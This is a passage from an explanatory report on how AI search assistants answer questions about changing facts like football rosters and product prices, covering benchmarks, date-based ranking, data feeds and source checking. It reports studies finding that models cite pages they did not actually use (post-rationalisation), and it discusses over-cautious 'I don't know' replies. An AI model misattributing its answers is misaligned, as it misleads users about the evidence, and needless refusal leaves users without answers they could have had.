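| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | Not tested |

GPT-5.2 gained 16 points with OpenAI's search system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 42 points with Anthropic's. The researchers did not control how many searches these systems ran and could only speculate about why the results differed. Still, the model's name is a poor guide to how well a search assistant will do.

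Using the same search system can also narrow the differences between models. A vendor's test, Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), compared four models in August, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their accuracy differed by up to 47.9 points without search, but only 5.6 points when they all used the search service You.com.

Scores are much lower on tests that require long searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before its creation. The best of 11 models, GPT-5.4, answered 43.2% correctly, and no model reached 2% without search. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), even leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. People solved only 31% of a LiveBrowseComp sample, although they had to try for at least two hours before giving up. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how assistants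 handle a question about one player.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports an experiment in which the researchers removed every document that supported the right answers to an older set of questions but left the search tool working. MiniMax M2.5 gave the right answer in at least one of four tries for 44.5% of the questions with no tools, but for only 8.0% with the depleted search. All six models did worse with the depleted search than without searching. Searching can therefore make an assistant less likely to name a player's current club correctly if no page in the search index reports it.

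Neither LiveNewsBench nor LiveBrowseComp includes questions whose answers are likely to change, so neither tests how well a model chooses between a player's old and new clubs.

### Ranking pages by date

A search system can favour recent pages by reducing the scores of older ones:

score = relevance × 2^(−age/h)

Relevance is how well the page matches the question, here from 0 to 1. The half-life, h, is the age at which a page has lost half its score. With h = 90 days, a page of relevance 0.9 that is 300 days old scores

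0.9 × 2^(−300/90) ≈ 0.09

and a page of relevance 0.6 that is 10 days old scores

0.6 × 2^(−10/90) ≈ 0.56

The newer page easily outranks the more relevant one. The more relevant page would rank first only if it were at most h × log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 53 days, older.

No single half-life suits every fact. If a value changes at an average rate r, the chance that a record of it is still right halves every (ln 2)/r. That is about 2.1 years for the player in the earlier examples, who moves every three years on average, and 2.1 days for the price, which changes every three days. A half-life of 90 days is too short for the player and too long for the price. It takes 90% off the score of a 300-day-old page about the player's club, which still has a 0.76 chance of being right, but only 7% off the score of a 10-day-old page about the price, which has a 0.04 chance of being right.

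In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) estimated the half-lives of real pages to decide how long a system can safely reuse saved search results. They ran a search for each of about 8,000 questions and fetched the top pages again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. Pages for questions about live scores and prices had a half-life of 3 hours, compared with 15 hours for finance and news and 16 days for slow-changing company and policy facts.

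These figures measure changes to pages, which aren't always changes to facts. Even pages about timeless facts had a half-life of only 22 days. A small language model classified only 34% of a set of 396 changes as affecting the answer.

Ranking by date also depends heavily on its settings. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds the two parts instead of multiplying them:

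score = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × 2^(−age/h)

With h at its default of 14 days, the older page in the example outscores the newer one by 0.63 to 0.60, but with h at 90 days, the newer page wins by 0.70 to 0.66. Grofsky's results also varied. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten, while the combined score did so 60% of the time. On a large set of computer login records, the combined score always succeeded with tuned settings and never with the default ones. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best rate of decay ranged from zero for stable medical diagnoses to a high value for political events, and that simply preferring the newest item made results worse.

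Even a well-chosen half-life fails when an old page is still right, or has become right again. Emil Tarrant's loan from Northport to Eastmoor ended on 1 July 2026, making him a Northport player again. By then, the report that he had joined Northport was a year old, and the report of his move to Eastmoor was about five months old. With equal relevance and h = 90 days, the Eastmoor report would score nearly five times as high as the Northport one.

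The opposite problem occurs when an old page looks new. A site may republish an article or change a banner or view counter, and the search engine may then treat the page as new. If the 300-day-old page in the example got today's date, its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.90 and it would rank above the page that really was recent. About two-thirds of the page changes Mansoor and colleagues checked left the answer the same, so a recent "last changed" date is weak evidence that anyone has updated the fact.

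### What a data feed returns

A data feed is a structured source, such as a league's roster database or a shop's price list, that software queries directly. The assistant doesn't need to choose between pages. It works out which player or product the question is about, sends that item's identifier to the database, and receives a record with a time stamp. A league's record for Tarrant might look like this:

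| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Player number | 48213 |
| Name | Emil Tarrant |
| Contract with | Southmere |
| Registered with | Southmere |
| Registered since | 14 August 2026 |
| Last updated | 5 December 2026, 08:00 UTC |

The record stores contract and registration separately, and its time stamp lets the software reject an old value. In FinVeriQA, an experimental assistant for questions about companies, a share price expires 60 seconds after the system fetches it.

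*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested a live price feed on Mistral-7B, a small open model, in November 2026. When asked for the share prices of ten large companies without any data, the model was wrong by 210% on average. With a live price in the prompt, its error was 0.00%. The researchers used the same data service for the prompts and the correct answers, so the test measured how accurately the model copied the price and did not check the feed itself.

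Structured input also helps when a model has to write more than one number. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two open models summarize 30 NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025, using a record of every play. Each record came in three formats: plain text, a table with one row per play, and JSON, which labels every value and groups related ones. The researchers then marked the errors in all 180 summaries by hand.

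| Errors per 100 words | Plain text | Table | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.05 | 3.20 | 2.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.04 | 2.92 | 2.14 |

JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen compared with plain text, even though the JSON version was more than five times as long. But at these rates, a summary of typical length still contained about 9 to 11 errors, including confused actions and wrong names. The models had to condense more than 450 plays, which is much harder than copying a player's club from one record, so feeds are more likely to give reliable rosters than reliable match reports.

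### What companies have connected

OpenAI's products can draw on live sports and financial feeds. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that shopping prices come from third-party providers. ChatGPT also has product data from shops that use Shopify, a service for building online stores, and other merchants can apply to send a feed directly. A separate tool, shopping research, takes several minutes to prepare a buyer's guide. It reads product pages on shops' public websites, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025).

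Google's recent additions centre on American football. On 9 September, *Get ready for the game with new football features in Search* (Ho, 2026) announced a live feed of each game, with play-by-play updates, and more detailed player and league statistics. People in the United States can also link AI Mode, Google's search assistant, to their accounts on Yahoo Fantasy or Sleeper, fantasy football services where people pick real players for imaginary teams.

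AI Mode can then read the user's current fantasy roster instead of relying on a typed list or screenshot. But that roster shows which players the user has picked, not which clubs employ them. Ho doesn't mention a feed of the clubs' own rosters, and neither company gives an accuracy figure for its feeds.

### Taking one price question apart

"How much are these headphones?" sounds as simple as "Which club does Gordon play for?" A complete answer depends on at least eight things.

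| Part of the question | Why the number can differ |
|---|---|
| Seller | Each shop sets its own price, and one marketplace page may list several sellers. |
| Variant | Size, storage, colour or model year can change the price. |
| Region | The same shop may charge different prices in different countries. |
| Currency | A dollar sign can mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. |
| Tax | American list prices usually leave out sales tax, while European ones usually include value-added tax. |
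| Membership | Subscribers, students or cardholders may pay less. |
| Stock | The cheapest offer may have sold out. |
| Moment | A sale may have ended since the page last changed. |

Suppose a shop lists the headphones at $200, gives members 10% off, adds 8% sales tax and charges $12 for delivery. A member's price of $180 before tax and delivery and a non-member's total of $228 are both current and correct.

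Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, such as the prices of the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro. A system that reused answers based only on how similar the questions were would have given both questions in every pair the same answer. Adding a check for different names caught 15 of the 20 pairs. The British consumer organisation Which? found that chatbots tended to give information for the United States unless the question mentioned the UK. In the same test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that stopped applying in October 2024.

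Some questions need information that a price list doesn't contain. In one example from *RPCBench* (2026), a shop's catalogue lists two pairs of volleyball knee pads at $21.53 and $24.99. A model can use the catalogue to identify the cheaper pair, but not the pair in a two-hour flash sale at a nearby shop, because the catalogue doesn't include information on local sales or stock.

A roster question has fewer parts than a price question. The assistant needs the right person, the right date, and the right meaning of "plays for". If it got each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would answer a three-part roster question correctly 86% of the time and an eight-part price question 66% of the time. The answer to a roster question is also the same for everyone who asks, and the league keeps an official record of it. A roster feed can therefore settle most questions about a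 player's club, while an assistant using a price feed also needs details about the buyer.

### How well assistants quote prices

The two most direct tests of shop prices come from companies that sell related services. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions about items such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. It used free and paid versions and asked each question five times per service, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). The same factual conflict came up repeatedly in 86% of the questions. That figure covers all product facts, not just prices, and doesn't mean 86% of the answers were wrong.

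The price results were better. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), 85% of 913 price answers matched the current listed price. The median error among the wrong answers was $300. An error that large could come from quoting a different model or size as easily as from an old price, but the article doesn't break down the causes.

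BeSeenByAI, which helps companies appear in AI answers, examined 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. It then chose 136 websites with no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with search on, what each brand charged. The assistants gave a price in 78.5% of their responses, compared with 96.7% for 50 pages that did show a price.

A price that isn't on the company's site may still be right, because a review site may list it. Of the answers for the 136 websites, 34% didn't cite the brand's own site. Where the researchers could compare the assistants' answers, the assistants gave conflicting prices for 39.2% of sites, and the researchers checked all 38 of these cases by hand.

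| Cause of the conflict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different company with the same name | 6 |
| Prices that were effectively the same | 4 |
| The researchers' own error | 1 |

In 23 of the 38 cases, the assistants were giving prices for different things. A fresher page might not have helped in those cases, but naming the plan and billing period in the question might have. The test was run only once, and two assistants that gave the same wrong price would not have shown up as a conflict.

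#### Finding a product that fits

Other tests measure whether an assistant can find a suitable product, with price as one of several requirements. OpenAI tested its shopping research tool this way, counting the share of recommended products that met the user's requirements for things like price, colour and material. Search Engine Journal reports that shopping research scored 52% and ChatGPT Search 37% on difficult requests. These figures date from November 2025, when the tool ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. They don't measure how often ChatGPT quotes a price correctly, and OpenAI recommends an ordinary ChatGPT response for a simple price check.

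*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 145 shopping tasks from 35 experts. GPT-5.2 scored 17.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.8%.

Success rates were higher in a newer test by the payment company Visa. Visa asked 22 shopping agents, assistants that can also place orders, to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the shopper and revealed only some of its needs at first, so the shopping agents had to ask for the rest. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they bought a suitable product about 57% of the time, and that the best two, from Google and Meta, did so 82% of the time. Roberts gives 15 shopping trips per agent, but the percentages fit 45 trips better, which would be 15 for each product.

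Price comparisons can also fail because an agent doesn't look closely enough. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a McGill University simulation with eight models. The models were less likely to choose the lowest price per unit when the instruction was vague and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost.

### What feeds do not solve

A data feed can supply information only about the sellers and products it includes. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT won't necessarily show every available product, and its "Best price" label is based only on the offers available to ChatGPT. The lowest price may be at a local shop that has no feed. Rosters are easier to cover in a major league than in a lower division, where perhaps nobody maintains a public database.

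Feeds also have delays. Suppose a feed copies a shop's prices at regular intervals of length T, and each price changes at an average rate r. Averaged over the time between updates, the chance that the feed has the current price is

(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If a price changes every three days on average, a feed updated daily has the right price about 85% of the time, and one updated hourly about 99%. For a player who moves every three years, even a daily roster feed is right more than 99.9% of the time. It is less reliable on the last day of a transfer window, when many players move within hours. OpenAI acknowledges that changes to prices and delivery terms can take time to appear in ChatGPT.

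Commercial interests affect which price a shopper sees. OpenAI says its product results are not advertisements and its partnerships don't influence them. But the first price shown usually comes from the first merchant on the list, which may not be the cheapest, and the ranking also considers availability, quality and whether the merchant makes the product. A "Budget-friendly" label may mean only that reviewers often mention good value. Sellers supply much of the data, and a low list price can leave out fees that appear at checkout. A price can also be current and match the seller's website exactly even though the shop is fake. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that assistants have steered shoppers towards shops set up by scammers.

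Finally, the software has to choose the right record. Even with a perfect roster database, an assistant would give the wrong team if it looked up Anthony Gordon the quarterback when the user meant a different Anthony Gordon. Rajpurohit and colleagues found a similar error when they asked the prototype FinVeriQA how the revenue and margins of the chipmaker NVIDIA had changed. The system chose the right type of data and checked every number in its answer, but the numbers belonged to a rival, AMD. It had read a sample file of AMD's figures and checked its answer against them without verifying which company they described.

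## Checking sources before answering

As FinVeriQA's mistake about NVIDIA shows, matching an answer to a source is only part of checking it. For a claim about the present, a full check has to establish five things:

- **Support:** the page makes the claim and doesn't just mention the same names.
- **Date:** the claim was true on the date the question asks about.
- **Entity:** the page is about the right person, team or product.
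- **Competence:** the source is in a position to know. A club knows who is in its squad and a shop knows its own prices, but a gossip column may know neither.
- **Independence:** sources that agree found out separately. Copies of one false article, such as the Durant trade story, count as a single source.

Suppose an assistant answers in December 2026 that Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United, and cites a match report from March.

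| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Pass | The report lists Gordon in Newcastle's team. |
| Date | Fail | His time at Newcastle ended on 30 June 2026. |
| Entity | Pass | The report is about the English winger, not the American quarterback. |
| Competence | Pass | The reporter watched him play. |
| Independence | Pass | Other reporters at the match named him too. |

More match reports wouldn't help, because they would all give information that was correct in March but no longer true in December. GPT-5.6 Luna's answer about PayPal's chief executive failed the same check, because the article it cited was out of date, even though it came from a competent source.

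The date check is the hardest because it requires evidence that nothing has changed since the source was published. A report can show that a player joined a club in 2023, but not that he is still there three years later. For that, the assistant needs a source that would show if he had left, such as the club's current squad list.

A recently published page can also contain outdated information. Hu and colleagues' guidelines for people who review answers distinguish when a claim was valid from when the page was published or updated. An August 2026 article about Gordon's best goals for Newcastle would be newer than his transfer but describe the period before it.

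The support check still catches many stale answers, because the cited page often contradicts them, as Walters and colleagues found.

### Whether the page produced the answer

An AI assistant can cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model might take the answer, Berlin, from a document and cite that document. Or it might produce the answer from its training and then add a citation to a document that supports it, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

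This makes little difference for Berlin, but it can matter for a fact that has changed. A model that starts from "Newcastle United" can easily find a supporting page, because the web has more than three years of them. Its citation may then pass the support check even though the model never searched for a transfer.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, often just a name, added it to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

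*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a control without the extra phrase. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

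The control showed that one of the three measures can mislead. When the model had already cited a passage for another sentence, it cited that passage again somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added phrase, it did so every time, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. The original 55% is therefore hard to interpret unless it counts only citations attached to the added phrase.

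Adding the words to relevant passages that the model had not cited moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the models and scoring were different. Three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

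These experiments show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. They don't prove that the answers came from stored knowledge, because adding text to a document could also change how the model arrives at its answer.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, but their links became less useful for checking them. Oumi, an AI startup, tested the summaries for the *New York Times* with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

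Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), instead gives the last two figures, 37% and 56%, as shares of all 158 questions that had usable summaries in both rounds, including those answered wrongly. Accuracy on these questions rose from 89% to 94%, so ungrounded answers made up about 42% of the correct ones in the first round and 60% in the second. The increase is about the same under either definition, but according to Webb it comes from 158 questions, not 4,326.

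"Ungrounded" is also a strict label, because one unsupported detail is enough for a summary to receive it. The February summaries contained about three claims each, and the linked passages supported 67% of them. In one example from Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. Oumi checked only the passages Google linked to, so some "unsupported" claims may have had support elsewhere on the same pages.

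Some wrong answers linked to a page that gave the right answer. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

Google disputes the results. Its spokesperson told Ortiz (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*) that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old test full of errors, and didn't reflect what people search for.

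The first objection has some merit. Oumi used its own model to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim, and it sells tools for building such models. Its staff checked some of the judgements by hand and found few errors, but one of the samples Webb describes had only 25 summaries. On the second objection, Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version made by Google. Errors in the answer key also wouldn't explain why fewer answers had full support.

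Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that the third objection was "somewhat valid". SimpleQA includes only questions that had led at least one older OpenAI model to invent an answer, so it is harder than everyday searches.

The test is also easier than a roster question because SimpleQA's rules exclude answers that change over time, so an old page was as good as a new one. The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure how often AI Overviews give a player's club from last season or an expired price.

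### Right pages among wrong ones

Hu and colleagues tested how well models choose between current and outdated pages. They used the same 144 questions about fast-changing facts as in their search study, but gave each model a fixed set of pages instead of letting it search. Every set included the right pages. The others were of four kinds:

- Outdated pages had once been right.
- Near-miss pages answered a slightly different question, for example about one country instead of the whole world.
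- Republished pages had outdated text with a new date.
- Fabricated pages were copies of right pages with the answer changed.

The republished and fabricated pages had invented addresses, such as totally-real-news.info. In the hardest version, the researchers hid the addresses of all the pages.

| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
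| Outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and near-miss | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| All four kinds | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| All four kinds, no addresses shown | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini lost about 6 points when the added pages were only outdated. A model can handle most outdated pages by using the newest page, but near-miss and republished pages may be newer than the right one. In a smaller test on 64 questions, varying the number of outdated pages between 5 and 20 made no clear difference, so the kind of page seems to matter more than the number.

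The fabricated pages also show why it matters that sources are independent. The researchers let several of them give the same wrong answer, which could mislead a model that counted how many pages agreed.

Even when given only the right pages, GPT-5.4-mini failed on 29% of the questions, many of which needed several steps of reasoning. A question about one player's club should be easier. Hu and colleagues left out larger models, such as GPT-5.4, because of the cost.

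#### Three remedies

The researchers tried three ways of helping the models choose between pages:

1. Reranking gives each page a score and keeps the top ten. The score is the page's relevance × 2^(−(age/365)²), where age is the number of days between the page's date and the end of the year in question. A page that is one year old keeps half its score, and a page that is two years old keeps a sixteenth.
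2. Filtering asks the model to list the pages that meet every requirement of the question, are current and seem trustworthy. The model then answers from those pages alone.
3. Structured comparison asks the model to copy the most useful passage from each page and note which answer it supports. The model then compares these notes and chooses the best-supported answer.

The table shows accuracy with all four kinds of added pages, first with addresses shown and then with them hidden.

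| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 43.1% / 34.0% | 43.1% / 34.7% | 34.8% / 28.6% |
| Reranking | 40.3% / 33.3% | 36.8% / 37.5% | 30.8% / 33.0% |
| Filtering | 57.6% / 43.1% | 59.0% / 43.1% | 19.8% / 18.9% |
| Structured comparison | 35.4% / 34.7% | 42.4% / 35.4% | 31.2% / 21.7% |

Filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's and Qwen's scores by 8 to 16 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that models can judge pages well when asked to, but use this ability much less when simply asked for an answer. Reranking did worse because a false page can easily match the topic and have a recent date.

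The paper doesn't explain why filtering hurt GLM. Almost all of the loss came from the SealQA questions, on which accuracy fell from 16.7% to 1.6% with addresses shown. Filtering had raised GLM's overall accuracy from 51.4% to 55.9% when the added pages were only outdated and near-miss ones. GLM may have kept the false pages and discarded the right ones, which it then couldn't get back when answering. A technical fault is also possible. The paper's appendix gives much higher averages for GLM with filtering, 41.4% and 36.4%, but these don't fit the paper's own results for the separate sets of questions.

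When the added pages were only outdated, GPT-5.4-mini scored 62.5% with each of the three remedies, slightly below its score without any remedy. The remedies therefore offer little help with outdated pages, the most common problem in roster questions.

#### Swapping the labels

Hu and colleagues also swapped the dates and web addresses of pages without changing the text. Swapping dates between correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping web addresses between correct pages and republished or fabricated ones lowered it by 23.6 points. The models were therefore judging pages partly by their dates and addresses.

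This is often sensible, because a reader also needs to know who published a page and when. But a date in the text, such as the start of Gordon's contract with Barcelona, is better evidence than the date on the page.

### Why sources disagree

The right response to a disagreement between sources depends on its cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five types. The table gives examples of these types for rosters and prices.

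| Type | What the assistant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer plainly | Every page gives Barcelona as Gordon's club. |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers | One page gives a price with tax and another without. |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Present the views neutrally | Writers disagree about whether Gordon was worth the fee. |
| Outdated information | Give the current value | Some pages still give Newcastle. |
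| Misinformation | Ignore the false page | One page reports a trade that never happened. |

The researchers collected Google results for 458 questions and had experts label each set of results. Google's snippets often lacked the context needed to label them. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history.

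With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in the right way 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them the correct type raised this by 24 percentage points on average, while having them work out the type themselves in a separate step raised it by 9.

Knowing the type of conflict helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning much less on outdated and false information, where its success rate rose from 74% to 80%, than on conflicting opinions, where it rose from 36% to 88%. A common error was to treat an old figure as a competing opinion. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one response gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources gave more than 260. A better response gave the latest figure, 279 as of March 2024, and labelled the others as older.

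Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation. Hu and colleagues' hardest test, in which about half of the added pages were republished or fabricated, therefore has a far worse mix of pages than an ordinary search.

#### A faster way to identify the cause

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 406 of the same questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type correctly for 70.0% of them, cost $3.65 per 1,000 questions and took 2.2 seconds on average. The paper also tested 11 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. These were right 50% to 67% of the time, cost at most $0.41 per 1,000 questions and took less than a second.

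For eight of the decision models, sending Gemini only the quarter of questions with the lowest model confidence gave results statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini for every question, at 25% to 37% of the cost. This makes the step cheap enough to run on every search, though it still gets about three in ten questions wrong.

Dates had no measurable effect on the decision models' choices, even though the task includes spotting outdated pages, perhaps because the text itself contains enough clues about time. This is consistent with the label-swapping result, because deciding why pages disagree is a different task from deciding which one is right. The decision models were worse than Gemini at spotting a single false source that the researchers planted.

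### Checking claim by claim

A long answer can contain many claims, and naming the wrong club can make several of them false, as in the match preview that put Emil Tarrant in the wrong team. Fact-checking software usually splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each and checks whether the evidence supports it.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems in September 2026. The table adds what their searches would cost at the earlier price of one cent each, and its last column gives results on two tests.

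| System | Searches per answer | Search cost per answer | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | $1.07 | 64% / 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | $0.36 | 57% / 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | $0.16 | 38% / 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | $0.03 | 42% / 36% |

EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same person or event and reuses the evidence. But even the best systems in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, so a pass from one of them is weak evidence that a claim is right.

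EAVer also skips the search when the model has high confidence in every claim in a group. This saves money on settled facts but is risky when a player has just changed clubs, because the model may have high confidence in a claim that names his old club. Searching for every claim about a current club or price, regardless of the model's confidence, would be safer.

After a search, judging claims against the evidence also costs money. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a GPT model judged 27,751 medical claims against evidence for $149.82, or about half a cent each. Checking live web pages can cost much more. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) tested services that find people who match a description, and checked their results with a separate web search for each requirement in the description. Checking the results of four services cost about $0.86 per query, and the web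 searches took about 50 seconds for each service.

Splitting an answer into claims also costs money, and *MedSNIP* (2026) found that this cost matters most for short answers. The answer to "Which club does Gordon play for?" contains only one claim and needs no splitting. For a squad of 25, comparing the whole list with the club's current squad page is cheaper than running 25 searches and also shows who is missing from the list.

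### When to decline

If the checks fail, an assistant can search again, answer with a warning or decline to answer. In a side test by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had to end its reply with one of a fixed set of verdicts, including "cannot verify". Its rate of confirming false claims was 17.5 percentage points lower than without this requirement.

Too much caution makes an assistant less useful. Khan and Bhuyan told four closely related models to reply "I don't know" when the passages didn't contain the answer. The models gave that reply 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions.

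Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, and a checker accepts 40% of the wrong ones, close to the rates for the best systems above, and 95% of the right ones. It accepts 4 wrong answers and 85.5 right ones, which cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to about 4.5%. But it also rejects 4.5 right answers along with 6 wrong ones. Withholding all the rejected answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good.

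The assistant could instead give the rejected answers with a warning. The user would then have 10 or 11 answers to check instead of 100, and could find 6 of the 10 errors. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues that Ortiz describes, about 90% of people chose to look up the answer themselves when a response began with words of doubt, while nearly 90% relied on the response when it began with words of certainty.

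Warnings are useful only if they are rare and specific. If a user asks which club a footballer plays for, the assistant could answer, "Newcastle United, according to a page from March 2026; I found no current squad list," so the user knows what to check. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes doesn't help with this, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. If the assistant has found the current squad list, it should name the club without hedging.

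### What a user can check in a minute

For a player's club or a place on a roster:

1. Open the assistant's link and find the sentence that names both the player and the team. A headline or snippet isn't enough.
2. Look for the date when the statement applied, and for words such as "on loan", "in talks" or "will join".
3. Open the team's current roster on its official website. The first line of a player's Wikipedia page is a quick alternative. His age or position will show whether it is the right person.
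4. If the pages disagree, look for an announcement from either team. Several articles that repeat the same report don't settle the matter.

For a price:

1. Open the product page on the shop's own website. If the shop is unfamiliar, make sure it is genuine before entering any payment details.
2. Match the exact model, size and seller, and check the country and currency.
3. Put the item in the basket to see whether it is in stock and what it costs with tax, delivery and any member discount.
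4. If the price is a sale price, find out when the sale ends, and check again before paying if the purchase has to wait.
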